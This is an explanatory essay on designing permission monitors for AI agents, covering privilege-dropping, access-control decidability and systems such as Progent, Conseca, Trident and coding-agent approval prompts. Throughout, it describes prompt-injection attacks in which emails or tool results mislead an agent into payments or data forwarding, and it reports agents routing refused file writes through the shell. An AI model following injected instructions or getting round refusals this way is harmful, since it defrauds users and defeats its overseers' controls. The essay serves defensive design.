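Six years after Chen and colleagues published their warning, Tsafrir and colleagues looked for a new example of the same mistake and found one in the first program they examined, the popular mail server Exim. The call Exim used drops the privilege completely on FreeBSD but can allow the program to regain it on Linux, Solaris and AIX.

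Their advice and that of Chen and colleagues carry over to agents with little change.

- Use an operation that states the full result. "The assistant now holds read and send" is safer than "remove pay", which may leave a second route in place.
- Drop permissions in an order that leaves the power to drop the rest. A Unix program should give up its groups before its user ID, because afterwards it may lack the privilege to change groups.
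- Inspect the result, since the faulty calls in sendmail all reported success.
- Try to regain what was dropped, and treat success as an error. According to slides from OpenBSD, the remote-login program OpenSSH does this on systems that lack the clearer call, and aborts if it gets the privilege back.
- Stop if a change fails halfway. Tsafrir and colleagues advise against merely returning an error, because the process may be left with a mixture of old and new identities.

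For the assistant, inspecting the result means checking every place a payment permission could remain, including cached tokens, standing rules and helper agents, and then running a harmless test to confirm that a payment fails.

Chen and colleagues also showed how to check a scheme systematically. Their program tried each ID-changing call from every relevant combination of IDs and recorded the results in a complete map of the possible changes. Combined with a model of an application, the map shows which lines of code might run with privilege. It also exposed a Linux bug in which a fourth ID, used for file access, could remain root after the other three had changed. This approach works because a process has few IDs and few calls that change them. Researchers had already answered in 1976 whether the same can be done for access rules in general.

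### When a procedure can prove that a right will not leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a fixed sequence of operations, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a user, program or object. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it.

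The starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right into a cell that lacks it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary table with arbitrary commands is safe. Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine. Newly created rows represent the cells of the machine's tape, rights represent the symbols on the tape and the machine's state, and each command carries out one step. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state, and no procedure can predict whether that will happen for every machine. They also showed that, for one particular fixed set of commands, no procedure can decide whether every possible starting table is safe.

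Restricting the commands changes the result.

| Restriction on the commands | Can a procedure decide whether a right leaks? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Rights only accumulate, and each command tests at most two conditions | No |
| Rights only accumulate, and each command tests one condition | Yes |
| Each command performs a single operation | Yes, but the general problem is NP-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponential time |
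| No command creates anything | Yes, but the worst cases are probably harder still |
| No command enters a right (shrink-only) | Yes, trivially, since nothing can leak |

In proving the result for single-operation commands, Harrison and colleagues assumed that deletions could be ignored when looking for a leak. Tripunitara and Li showed that this assumption was wrong and gave a corrected proof, so the result still holds.

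The cause of the flaw matters for revocable permissions. Under the 1976 definition, a right leaks if a command enters it into a cell that lacked it immediately before. Under another definition, which Tripunitara and Li think is closer to what the original researchers meant, the cell must have lacked the right at the start. Suppose the assistant starts with permission to pay, gives it up after paying the caterer, and regains it after reading a later email. The 1976 definition counts this as a leak, but the alternative does not, because the assistant could pay at the start. Tripunitara and Li find the alternative more intuitive for operating systems, but the 1976 definition is more useful for an agent that reads outsiders' text between giving up a permission and regaining it.

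Harrison and colleagues wrote that their theorem "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, because it only forces them to consider restricted or individual cases. Li and Tripunitara go further in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, calling it a myth that the question is undecidable whenever users can pass on rights. They give a procedure for deciding it in one well-known scheme of that kind, with a running time that grows with the cube of the input size.

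A typical agent policy is small enough to check exhaustively. Fifteen permissions, the number in Noyan's experiment, can form 2^15 = 32,768 different sets. If the rules also depend on ten yes-or-no facts, there are 2^25 combinations, or about 34 million, and a computer can apply every rule to each of them. Exhaustive checking becomes difficult when the agent can create things that hold permissions, such as helper agents, tokens and scheduled jobs. A designer can cap their number or have the analysis treat all helpers as one helper with their combined permissions. The second approach may raise false alarms but will not miss a leak.

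Some rules restore a permission if a language model judges the request reasonable. Nobody can list in advance which requests the model will accept, so analysts should assume it may accept any of them. Their result is then a worst case, which is everything the agent could reach if the model accepted every request.

Harrison and colleagues recommend removing reliable users from the table before asking whether a right can leak. The office manager, for example, can give the assistant permission to pay, so any table that includes her is trivially unsafe. But a reviewer who removes a user assumes that an attacker cannot persuade that user. That may be a fair assumption about the manager, but a model that approves requests on her behalf should stay in the table.

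A ceiling C makes that search unnecessary for permissions outside C. If every grant must pass a check against C and nobody can edit C during the task, no grant can add a permission outside it, however complicated the other rules are. The ceiling doesn't show whether the assistant could regain permission to pay after the caterer's second email, because that permission is inside C. It also limits only permissions, not what the assistant can cause indirectly. The assistant could still trigger a payment by forwarding an invoice to a program that pays it, so that program has to be checked separately.

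### Reissuing permissions for each request

Zhu and Wang's design shows how a revocable scheme under a ceiling can work for agents. The ceiling is the organization's static policy, which lists everything the agent's credential may ever do. When a user makes a request, a gateway derives a short-lived certificate from the user's own message alone, so an email or attachment cannot directly supply the certificate's terms. The certificate specifies the kinds of action requested, the records involved, limits on the effects, a confidence score and an expiry time.

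The gateway then hides every tool that the certificate doesn't justify. For example, if the user asked for a summary, the export tool would stay hidden even if the credential allowed exports. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway checks the tool, its arguments and its predicted effect against both the certificate and the static policy. It can run the call, refuse it, ask the user what they meant, save it as a draft, calculate its effects first or ask for confirmation.

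Their monotone session condition says that for every application a and request u:

Visible(a, u) ⊆ Visible(a)

The left side of the condition is the set of tools the agent can see during this request, and the right side is the set the static policy allows the application. The condition does not compare one step with the next. In Zhu and Wang's example, a user asks the agent to find duplicate records, show them, and delete the one the user approves. The first certificate allows reading, and once the user has picked a record, a second allows deleting it. The agent gains a permission during the task, so the scheme is not shrink-only.

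Zhu and Wang separate two guarantees. The first is that a wrong or manipulated certificate can never let the agent exceed the static policy, provided every call goes through the gateway. The second is that the agent stays within the user's actual request. This is harder to guarantee because the certificate must describe the request correctly and the gateway must correctly predict each call's effects.

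Tests of the whole system ran three open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B) on 34 synthetic tasks, three times each, for 306 trials. In the 198 trials where the task was an attack or was ambiguous, the gateway accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request, but no unsafe action ran. The other 108 trials used legitimate tasks, and none finished without review. Of these, 36 produced a draft for a person to check, and most of the rest failed because the model produced a malformed call.

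The absence of unsafe actions is weak evidence, because the system completed no legitimate tasks and so probably couldn't have completed a harmful one. The trials also didn't test the same models with the certificates turned off, so they can't show how much the certificates contributed. In a separate comparison without language models, covering 176 tasks, certificates reduced a combined measure of unsafe exposure from 100% to zero. That measure counts a task as unsafe if an unjustified high-risk tool is merely visible, and the system without certificates did nothing to hide such tools. Zhu and Wang also wrote the tasks and the ideal certificates used in that test.

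The 40 drafts are more informative. In 24, the call enlarged an amount and the certificate set no limit or too weak a limit. In the other 16, a misleading tool description made a harmful action look like the creation of a record. When Zhu and Wang tested the models on writing certificates, the models identified the kind of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases but the exact records in only 18% to 58%. Stronger models would probably do better, but this weakness matters for the caterer's invoice, where "a payment" is easy to recognize and the payee and amount determine whether it is the right payment.

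According to a recalculation from the recorded trials, stricter handling of limits would have removed all 40 drafts but also cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang wrote the stricter rules after seeing the failures, so the rules might do worse on new tasks.

### The risk that each regrant adds

A little arithmetic shows when restoring permissions is worth it. Let p be the chance that an email misleads the assistant into attempting an attacker's payment. Let q be the chance that the system grants the payment permission when a misled assistant asks for it. Suppose n emails arrive during the task, the first before the legitimate payment and the others after it. If p is small and about the same for every email, the chance of a fraudulent payment is roughly:

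- shrink-only: p, because only the first email arrives while the assistant can pay
- granted when needed: n × p × q, because any email can prompt a request

Granting on demand is safer if q is less than 1/n. With the caterer's two emails, the grant decision has to stop more than half of the bad requests. If the assistant handles fifty emails in the same task, it has to stop more than 98%.

The value of q depends mostly on what the granting component reads. A rule that compares the payee with the vendor directory doesn't process the email's arguments, so q may be close to zero if the directory is correct. A model that reads the same email as the assistant is likely to fail in the same cases, so q may be close to one. Progent's policy updates had this weakness.

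Unlike a shrink-only scheme, a scheme that restores permissions needs a person or program to receive requests and a stored record of whether each permission may return. An attacker can try to influence either one. The new grant can also lose conditions that the old one had. If the manager first allowed one payment to the caterer of up to $2,000, a request to "restore payment access" might allow payment to any vendor. Each new grant should therefore repeat the full conditions.

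A designer can get most of both benefits by letting permissions come and go under a ceiling that only shrinks:

A(t) ⊆ C(t) and C(t+1) ⊆ C(t)

In the six-step task, the ceiling would follow the table column with 16 permission-steps, and the permissions in force would follow the column with 6. At step 2, the assistant could look up the vendor but not pay. At step 5, an attacker who got every request approved could obtain only read and send, because the ceiling no longer includes payment after step 3. The chance of a fraudulent payment falls to about p × q, no matter how many emails follow. The drawback is that if the bank rejects the payment a day later, the assistant can't try again until the manager starts a new task.

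The assistant itself can tell the monitor that it has finished with a permission. If an attacker tricks it into saying so too early, the task stops but the attacker gains no access. But the sendmail case suggests that the assistant should not be able to drop permissions that safety steps rely on, such as writing to the audit log or alerting the manager.

Another way to avoid regrants is to split the task between two programs. One reads the emails and never has permission to pay. The other can pay but receives only an invoice reference, and looks up the account and the amount in the firm's records. Each can have fixed or shrink-only permissions. Current coding agents offer little support for this split. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared agents with operating systems and listed privilege separation among the protections that agents lack. In their experiments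 on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, helper agents inherited their parent's permissions, and a file write that the file tool refused could still go through the command shell. A firm that wants the split would have to run the two programs as separate processes and give the bank credential only to the one that pays.

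## Widening permissions within limits set in advance

A ceiling limits how far permissions can grow during a task, but the system still has to decide which permissions to add. The relevant facts often come from text that outsiders wrote. In Progent, Conseca and Trident, a language model writes the rules and ordinary code enforces them. The designs differ in what the model reads before it writes a rule and who must approve the rule before it takes effect.

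### Progent: automatic narrowing and approved expansion

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount or a list of recipients. The monitor applies the rules that forbid calls first, and it blocks any call that no rule covers. When a call is blocked, the agent by default gets an error message with the reason and can try something else.

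The policy changes as the agent works. In their example, a user asks an agent to do what Alice's weekly to-do email lists.

1. From the request alone, a model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes three more permissions: reading mail, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
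3. The lookup returns the user's Slack name, and the model proposes allowing messages to that name only. This is a narrowing, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the injection fools the model into proposing permission to send email, that is another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

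A solver decides whether a proposed change is a narrowing or an expansion. It is a program that can check a statement for all possible argument values without trying them one by one. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent installs a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy that drops one recipient and adds another fails this test, so it counts as an expansion even though the number of recipients is the same. Between approvals, the allowed set can only shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

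An organization can also write generic policies, which stay fixed across tasks and take priority over the model's policy. They are weaker than an upper limit on permissions, because the monitor uses the model's policy for any call that no generic rule covers. A generic policy therefore restrains the model only through the calls it explicitly forbids. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy allows nothing outside the generic one, but under their own definitions this can fail for any call the generic policy doesn't mention. To set a real upper limit, an administrator has to forbid everything outside it, including tools added later.

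On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the policy written from the request alone cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. Updates to the policy lowered it to 1.0%, even though every expansion was approved automatically, probably because only 6% of the updates were expansions. But approvals are more common than that percentage suggests. When *Trident* tested Progent on the same benchmark with four other models, Progent made 1.06 to 1.62 approval requests per attacked run.

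### What the policy updater reads

Xiang and colleagues object that Progent passes tool results without restriction to the model that updates its policies, so an attacker can target that model as well as the agent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern and adds that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on people writing correct and complete policies by hand.

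Progent limits the problem in two ways. The model first decides, without seeing the result, whether the latest tool call could justify a policy update, and reads the result only if it could. The solver then detects any update that would widen the policy, so an injection that misleads the model cannot widen it without approval.

The protection then depends on what the approver sees. If a proposed rule allows payments to anyone, a user can approve it without seeing the attacker's account number. This may be how some attacks on Progent in ReplanInject succeeded even though no approval request showed the attacker's call.

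Automatic narrowing can also go wrong. Suppose the policy allows payment to any account, and the model narrows it to the account number printed in the caterer's email. The solver accepts the change because it only removes permissions, but whoever wrote the email has now determined which account can be paid. Progent also checks each call separately, so a rule that caps payments at $2,000 would allow ten payments of $2,000.

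### Conseca: a policy written from trusted information only

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, keep untrusted text away from the model that writes the agent's policy. In their design, called Conseca, that model uses only the user's request, the tool documentation and whatever else the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, the other trusted material included the date and time, email addresses and categories, and the names of files and folders. The agent can still read any untrusted text it needs for the task.

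In one example, the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The resulting policy lets the agent send email only from the user's account, to company addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids it from deleting anything. Each rule comes with a short reason that an expert can compare with the rule.

The developer faces a trade-off in choosing which information to treat as trusted. If the model can see colleagues' addresses, it can permit emails to particular colleagues instead of the whole company. But Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address is long enough to hold a malicious instruction. File names pose a similar risk if outsiders can name attachments that end up in the user's folders.

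In a small test with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent completed an average of 12.0 of 20 tasks with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy, and none with a fixed policy that blocked every change. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to do the tasks in urgent emails.

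Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that open-ended requests are a weak point for Conseca. If a user tells an agent to do whatever their manager asks for in an email, the policy writer has little basis for predicting which actions to allow. Conseca also writes its policy only once, so it can't add a permission after the agent reads the email and learns what the manager wants.

### Resolving a choice and expanding a grant

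Zhou and Zhang distinguish between settling a choice that a grant leaves open and widening the grant. Suppose a user allows an agent to send a report to a partner company's contact. The agent can settle who the contact is from reliable evidence, such as a trusted directory that lists Alice. If a document then asks the agent to copy in Bob, doing so would widen the grant, so someone entitled to approve the change must agree to it.

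An answer that authorizes an action must come from someone entitled to authorize it, even when the form of the answer is restricted. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that checks whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". A "yes" carries very little information but can release confidential data, so the question has to go to someone authorized to approve the release. A user can also give authority in advance, for example by letting the agent follow a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions.

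Trident automates choices within the permissions already granted and requires approval only to expand them. A system can do this safely if it can tell when a choice would expand its permissions.

### Trident's three models

Trident divides the agent's work among three language models, and a reference monitor checks everything they produce.

- The planner chooses the tool calls but never reads raw untrusted text. Instead of an email's body, it receives a handle, which is a label for contents that the monitor keeps sealed. The planner can pass a handle to a tool, for example to send a drafted reply, without seeing what the reply contains.
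- The data model reads untrusted text and answers the planner's questions about it. It has no tools or permissions and starts afresh with each question.
- The policy model writes rules from the user's request, the administrator's policy and the tool descriptions. It never sees tool results, the planner's proposals or the monitor's refusals.

The policy model must not receive the planner's proposals because they depend partly on answers drawn from the email. If a blocked call led the policy model to write a new rule, an attacker could influence that rule through the planner. So when no rule covers a call, Trident's monitor refuses it or refers it to the user.

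The sealing worked well in the ReplanInject tests. About 90% of the injected text typically reached the models in Progent and in the undefended agent, while no piece longer than 46 characters reached a Trident planner. Every piece of 24 or more characters that reached a Trident planner also appeared in a clean run of the same task or in the planner's own proposals.

### Three layers of policy

*Trident* explains the design with a version of the caterer's invoice example. The user's manager, Jane, has forwarded a caterer's email about a team event. The user tells the agent to do what the email asks, pay from the team account and let Jane know when it is done. Three policies apply to the task.

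- An administrator writes the root policy before deployment, and it covers every task. It allows payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file, and email to colleagues and the vendors' listed contacts. Neither the agent nor the user can change it.
- The policy model writes the task ceiling from the user's request. It allows one payment, plus messages to Jane and one vendor contact.
- The task policy contains what the agent may do now. At first it allows the agent to read Jane's email and reply to her, but not to pay anyone.

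Each policy is a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. It can therefore limit the number of calls or require one call before another. It can also save a value, such as the sender of the forwarded email, and allow replies only to that person.

A call can obtain permission by four routes.

| Source of the permission | Must the root policy allow the call? | Must the task ceiling allow it? | How long the permission lasts |
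|---|---|---|---|
| The initial task policy | Yes | Yes | As long as the policy's current state allows the call |
| A template filled in during the task | Yes | Yes | A fixed number of uses |
| A new rule that the user requests and confirms | Yes | No | Until the task ends or its uses run out |
| An approval of one call | Yes | No | That exact call, once |

Calls can exceed the task ceiling, so a reviewer who wants to know the worst that could happen should study the root policy. The monitor can even let a call exceed the ceiling without asking anyone, because it approves a call on the user's behalf when every argument is trusted, even if an answer drawn from the email led the planner to propose that call.

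### From the vendor lookup to a single payment

At the start of the task, only the email names the vendor to pay, but the administrator can still write the payment rule in advance and leave the account blank. *Trident* calls such a rule a template. This template allows one payment of up to $5,000 to an account θ that the monitor has taken from the vendor records.

1. Before the agent reads the email, the policy model selects this template and a similar one for writing to the vendor's contact. It may narrow a template but cannot widen one or write its own. If the user had set a limit of $2,500, it could have lowered the cap to match.
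2. The agent opens the email, and the planner receives a handle.
3. The planner sends the data model a form asking whether the email contains an invoice, which of the three vendors sent it, what the amount is and how to reply. The planner sees the first two answers. The amount and the reply stay sealed.
4. The vendor is Panera, so the planner looks up Panera in the vendor records. The monitor notes which tool, record and field supplied the account number and substitutes that number for θ. The task policy now allows one payment to Panera's account.
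5. The planner proposes the payment and passes the amount as a handle. The monitor confirms that the amount is within the cap and the account is Panera's, then runs the payment.
6. The successful payment uses up the permission. If the caterer's email also asks for a small damage fee, the second payment exceeds the task ceiling and goes to the user.

Suppose the email also claims that the caterer's bank details have changed. The new account is not in the vendor records, so the root policy blocks the payment and the user never sees a request to approve it.

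The email can still affect the payment. It might lead the data model to return one of the other two vendors, or it might contain a false amount. No trusted record contains the correct amount, so only the cap limits that error.

### What the monitor checks before the task starts

The monitor checks that the initial task policy fits inside the task ceiling and that the task ceiling fits inside the root policy. A(P) is again the set of calls that policy P allows, now regardless of order. L(P) is the set of call sequences that P allows from the start. R(θ) is a template with its blank filled in by θ.

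A(initial) ⊆ A(ceiling) ⊆ A(root)

L(initial) ⊆ L(ceiling) ⊆ L(root)

A(R(θ)) ⊆ A(ceiling), for every selected template R and every permitted θ

The second condition detects differences that the first misses. For example, a policy that allows two payments may contain exactly the same calls as one that allows a single payment, but it permits a longer sequence. The third condition covers all three vendors before the agent identifies which one sent the invoice, so the monitor can fill in the account later without using a model to judge the result.

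A solver searches for a counterexample to each condition. If it finds one, the policy model receives the counterexample and can correct the policy, up to a fixed number of attempts. If the solver times out, the policy does not pass.

These checks support Trident's first theorem, authority confinement. Let Enabled(t) be the calls that the task policy allows at step t. Let E(t) be all the calls covered so far by the initial policy, by every permitted way of filling in the selected templates, and by any new rules the user has confirmed. At every step,

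Enabled(t) ⊆ E(t) ⊆ A(root)

and at the start, E(0) ⊆ A(ceiling). In plain words, the agent's current permissions always lie within a set derived from trusted inputs, and that set always lies within the administrator's policy. Every call that runs must also pass the root policy, even if the user approved it individually.

The theorem distinguishes resolving a choice from expanding a grant. The vendor lookup adds a payment to Enabled(t) but leaves E(t) unchanged, because E(0) already included payments to each of the three vendors. Only a new rule that the user confirms can make E(t) larger.

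### Measuring the email's influence

Within these limits, the email can still affect what the agent does, and Trident measures this influence in bits. When the planner sees an answer drawn from untrusted text, the answer must come from a fixed list of n possibilities, and it costs log₂(n) bits. For the invoice form:

- whether there is an invoice: log₂(2) = 1 bit
- which of three vendors sent it: log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits

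The monitor deducts these 2.58 bits from an influence budget, β. The planner can also learn something from whether a query or a tool call succeeds, so the monitor deducts one bit from a feedback budget, σ, whenever the outcome could depend on hidden information. The form and the payment each use one bit of σ. When a budget runs out, the planner gets no more answers of that kind.

By the second theorem, an attacker can produce at most 2^(β+σ) different observable traces by changing the untrusted text, if everything else stays the same, including the models' random choices and the user's responses. An observable trace records the planner's proposals, the replies it received and the calls that ran, but not the contents of handles.

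With β = 3 and σ = 2, the limit is 2^5 = 32 traces. The invoice form and the payment use 4.58 bits, enough for 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 traces, but only ten of these can occur. If the form fails, there is one trace. If the email contains no invoice, there are three, one for each vendor answer. If there is an invoice, there are six, because a payment to each of the three vendors can succeed or fail. With both budgets at zero, the attacker cannot change the trace.

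The bound is much looser for realistic tasks. Depending on the model, the median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback. A total of 24 bits allows about 17 million traces, and 36 bits allows about 69 billion. The researchers set the budgets too high to stop anything in their main tests, so Trident's low attack rates came from sealing, policies and user approvals.

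They also used the recorded runs to estimate the effect of tighter budgets. Capping each budget at 32 bits would have lowered GPT-4.1's completion rate under attack by about 5 percentage points and its attack success rate by 1 point. An administrator could instead base the caps on clean runs. Caps high enough for 95% of the successful ones would have lowered the completion rate by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model.

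A small number of traces does not guarantee safety, because one bit can be enough to select a harmful action if the policy permits it. The bound also does not count changes inside handles, so an invoice for $1,200 and one for $4,900 can produce the same trace.

### What the proof covers

The researchers proved both theorems and checked the proofs in Lean, a system for verifying mathematics by computer. The proofs do not assume that any of the language models behaves correctly, but they apply to a mathematical description of the monitor rather than to the Python program that implements it. Another tool, Nagini, verified parts of that program, including policy enforcement and budget accounting, but nobody has yet verified all of it.

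The theorems also rest on assumptions about the surrounding system.

- Every tool call passes through the monitor, and each model sees only the information meant for it. The planner cannot learn anything from timing, for example.
- Tools correctly declare everything they read and change.
- The monitor tracks which stored values depend on untrusted text, and treats a value as untrusted when it cannot tell.
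- The root policy stays fixed, the solver never approves a false condition, and the user and the approval screen are trustworthy.
- Calls run one at a time, and every permitted call succeeds.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because banks reject payments and services time out. The proof doesn't cover payments whose outcome is unknown, or two agents paying at the same moment.

The theorems also assume that the administrator has correctly identified which sources outsiders cannot write to, so they give no protection if an attacker gets the vendor records changed.

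### Costs and remaining risks

Administrators have to write root policies by hand, and an attack can exploit any gap. With a careful user, one of 909 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Trident running on gpt-oss-120b. The attack used an injected instruction to visit a web page, which the root policy for Slack tasks allowed without approval.

The researchers measured how much the hand-written policies contribute by replacing them with generic ones that allowed all reading but required a task rule or an approval for every change. With GPT-4.1, completion under attack on ReplanInject fell by only 1.7 percentage points, and approval requests rose from 0.91 to 1.07 per run. When the user granted every request, the attack success rate rose from 4.1% to 5.8%. A firm could therefore start with a generic policy and lose little on similar tasks, but that policy would not stop a payment to an unknown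 account once the user had approved it.

Trident does not check whether a document is true, and it cannot prevent harm that needs no tool call, such as a misleading summary. Its guarantees also do not cover confidentiality. For example, an outsider who sends a meeting invitation can work out from the agent's acceptance that the user had nothing else planned then.

With GPT-4.1, a ReplanInject run cost 3.8 times as much as one with Progent. Runs took an average of 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Sonnet 4.5. The monitor and the tools accounted for less than 6% of that time, and the language models for nearly all the rest.

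Better models would probably prevent more failures than looser rules. The researchers read the logs of 48 failed runs. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18, the data model answered incorrectly or the planner stopped too early. Only one run failed because the planner needed text that Trident had sealed.

### Choices for the designer

A firm can use templates without adopting all of Trident. Its rule for the caterer's invoice, which allows payment of up to $2,000 to the account on file, is already close to a template. To use such a rule to widen permissions, the designer has to decide four things.

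The administrator should write the permission limits that nobody can exceed during a task. A model can draft narrower rules, or a new rule that the user asks for, if code checks the draft and the user confirms the exact version that passed.

Whoever writes a rule should base it on the user's request and on records that outsiders cannot edit. The agent may use an email to choose among options that the rule already covers. For each blank in a template, the designer should specify which record and field can fill it, because requiring only "a trusted source" could allow an account number from an unrelated record.

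The firm needs one limit on what the agent may do without asking and a wider one on what a user may approve. If users could approve only what the agent may already do, the agent could not finish a task that unexpectedly needed more. Without any limit on approvals, a single careless one could send money anywhere.

A payment template can pay out at most its cap multiplied by its number of uses, so a $5,000 template with ten uses can pay out $50,000. The designer has to decide how many uses to allow and what resets the count. If every incoming invoice starts a new task, a limit of one payment per task doesn't cap the day's total, and the firm needs a daily or monthly limit that the monitor tracks across tasks.

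## Asking a person or a model to approve more

When no existing rule covers a tool call, the system has to refuse it or ask a person or a model to approve it. An approval can apply to just one action, such as a single payment, or also to every later payment to the same vendor, and the two choices are often side-by-side buttons.

### What each answer adds

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a person allow a shell command once or choose "don't ask again". According to Anthropic, "don't ask again" is usually saved in a settings file and applies to every later session in the same code repository, while a similar answer about editing files lasts only until the session ends. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. They can also add a command to a saved allow list so that Codex doesn't ask about it in later runs.

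Let a be the action on the screen, and let K be the set of actions that a lasting answer will match, including a. The three answers change A(t) as follows:

- Once: A(t) gains a, and loses it when a has run.
- For the session: A(t) gains all of K until the session ends.
- Always: A(t) gains all of K, and A(0) contains K in every later task that reads the stored rule.

Often, the person who clicks to approve hasn't chosen K. When Claude Code asks to run "npm test", which runs a project's tests, it offers to remember "npm test *", which matches the command with any options after it. Codex also sometimes proposes the rule to save, and OpenAI advises users to review the proposal carefully. Claude Code offers to save an approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow, which is a good requirement for any approval screen.

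Suppose the caterer's invoice is for $2,600, above the firm's $2,000 limit, and the assistant asks the manager for approval. She could give either of two answers, which have little in common besides the payee.

| | Approve this payment | Always allow payments to this vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The one ending 4471 | Whichever one the directory lists that day |
| Amount | $2,600 | Any, unless the rule has a cap |
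| Number of payments | One | Any |
| Occasion | This invoice | Any email that leads the assistant to pay the caterer |
| End | When the payment has run | When somebody deletes the rule |

If the caterer bills twice for the same event, the assistant asks again before paying the second bill if it has only a one-time approval, but pays without asking under the standing rule.

A standing rule approves every payment it matches, so for those payments it raises q, the chance that the system grants a misled assistant's request, to 1. The manager could keep most of the convenience with a narrower rule, such as one that allows the caterer one payment a month of up to $3,000, to the account ending 4471, until the end of June.

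### How people answer

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the most quoted figure, that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Neither post explains how Anthropic measured this. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

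Anthropic's August post reports an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for automatic review. Even so, the drop in refusals suggests that asking more often makes each answer less reliable.

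Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 people who use coding agents how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Of the others, 67% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Across the seven kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

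Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues still found this association after adjusting for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more prompts. Inspecting the exact changes an agent made to code was the only habit clearly associated with more careful approval. The data are self-reported and come from a sample that does not represent developers in general, and approving a harmless kind of action without close review can be sensible.

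Many users also choose not to be asked for permission. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule for Bash, a program that runs text commands, by June 2026. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent because the agent can write and run any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Adding prompts to make a scheme safer may therefore lead some users to turn them all off.

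### What phones and web logins tried first

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions at installation, and the user had to accept them all or not install the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and that only 3% of people in an online survey correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Since Android 6, released in 2015, apps have asked for sensitive permissions, such as location access, while they run.

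Asking people at the moment of use gives them some context, but if their answer is lasting, it also covers later uses in other contexts. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera and colleagues recorded when apps on 36 people's phones used protected data and asked the owners about particular occasions. At least 80% of the owners would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block over a third of requests. In 2020, Android 11 added an "only this time" answer for the location, camera and microphone. Likewise, if the office manager approves one catering bill, the firm learns little about whether she would approve the next.

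On the web, people usually use a standard called OAuth to let one program access their account at another service. They approve scopes, which are named kinds of access such as reading a calendar. With incremental consent, the program asks for a scope only when the user reaches a feature that needs it. The program cannot add a scope by renewing an old token, so wider access requires a new authorization.

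The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, included a similar procedure in its November 2025 specification. If an agent's token is too narrow, the tool's server can refuse the call and list the scopes it requires. The agent's software then requests a new authorization and retries the call a limited number of times. For the caterer's invoice, the new scope might be "make payments". The manager would be asked at the right moment, but her approval would cover every payment until the token expires, so the firm's own monitor would still have to check the payee, the account and the amount.

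### Letting a model answer

Claude Code and Codex can now send most approval questions to a second model. In Claude Code, this feature is called auto mode, and Anthropic has made it the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in one popular code editor. Claude Code handles each call in a fixed order.

1. It applies the user's rules. A rule that forbids a call overrides one that requires a question, which overrides one that allows the call. Auto mode sets aside any allow rule so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code.
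2. It allows most file reading, and most edits inside the working folder, without review.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way to continue.

Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that answers Codex's requests to go beyond those limits. Auto-review does not widen the sandbox itself.

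| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
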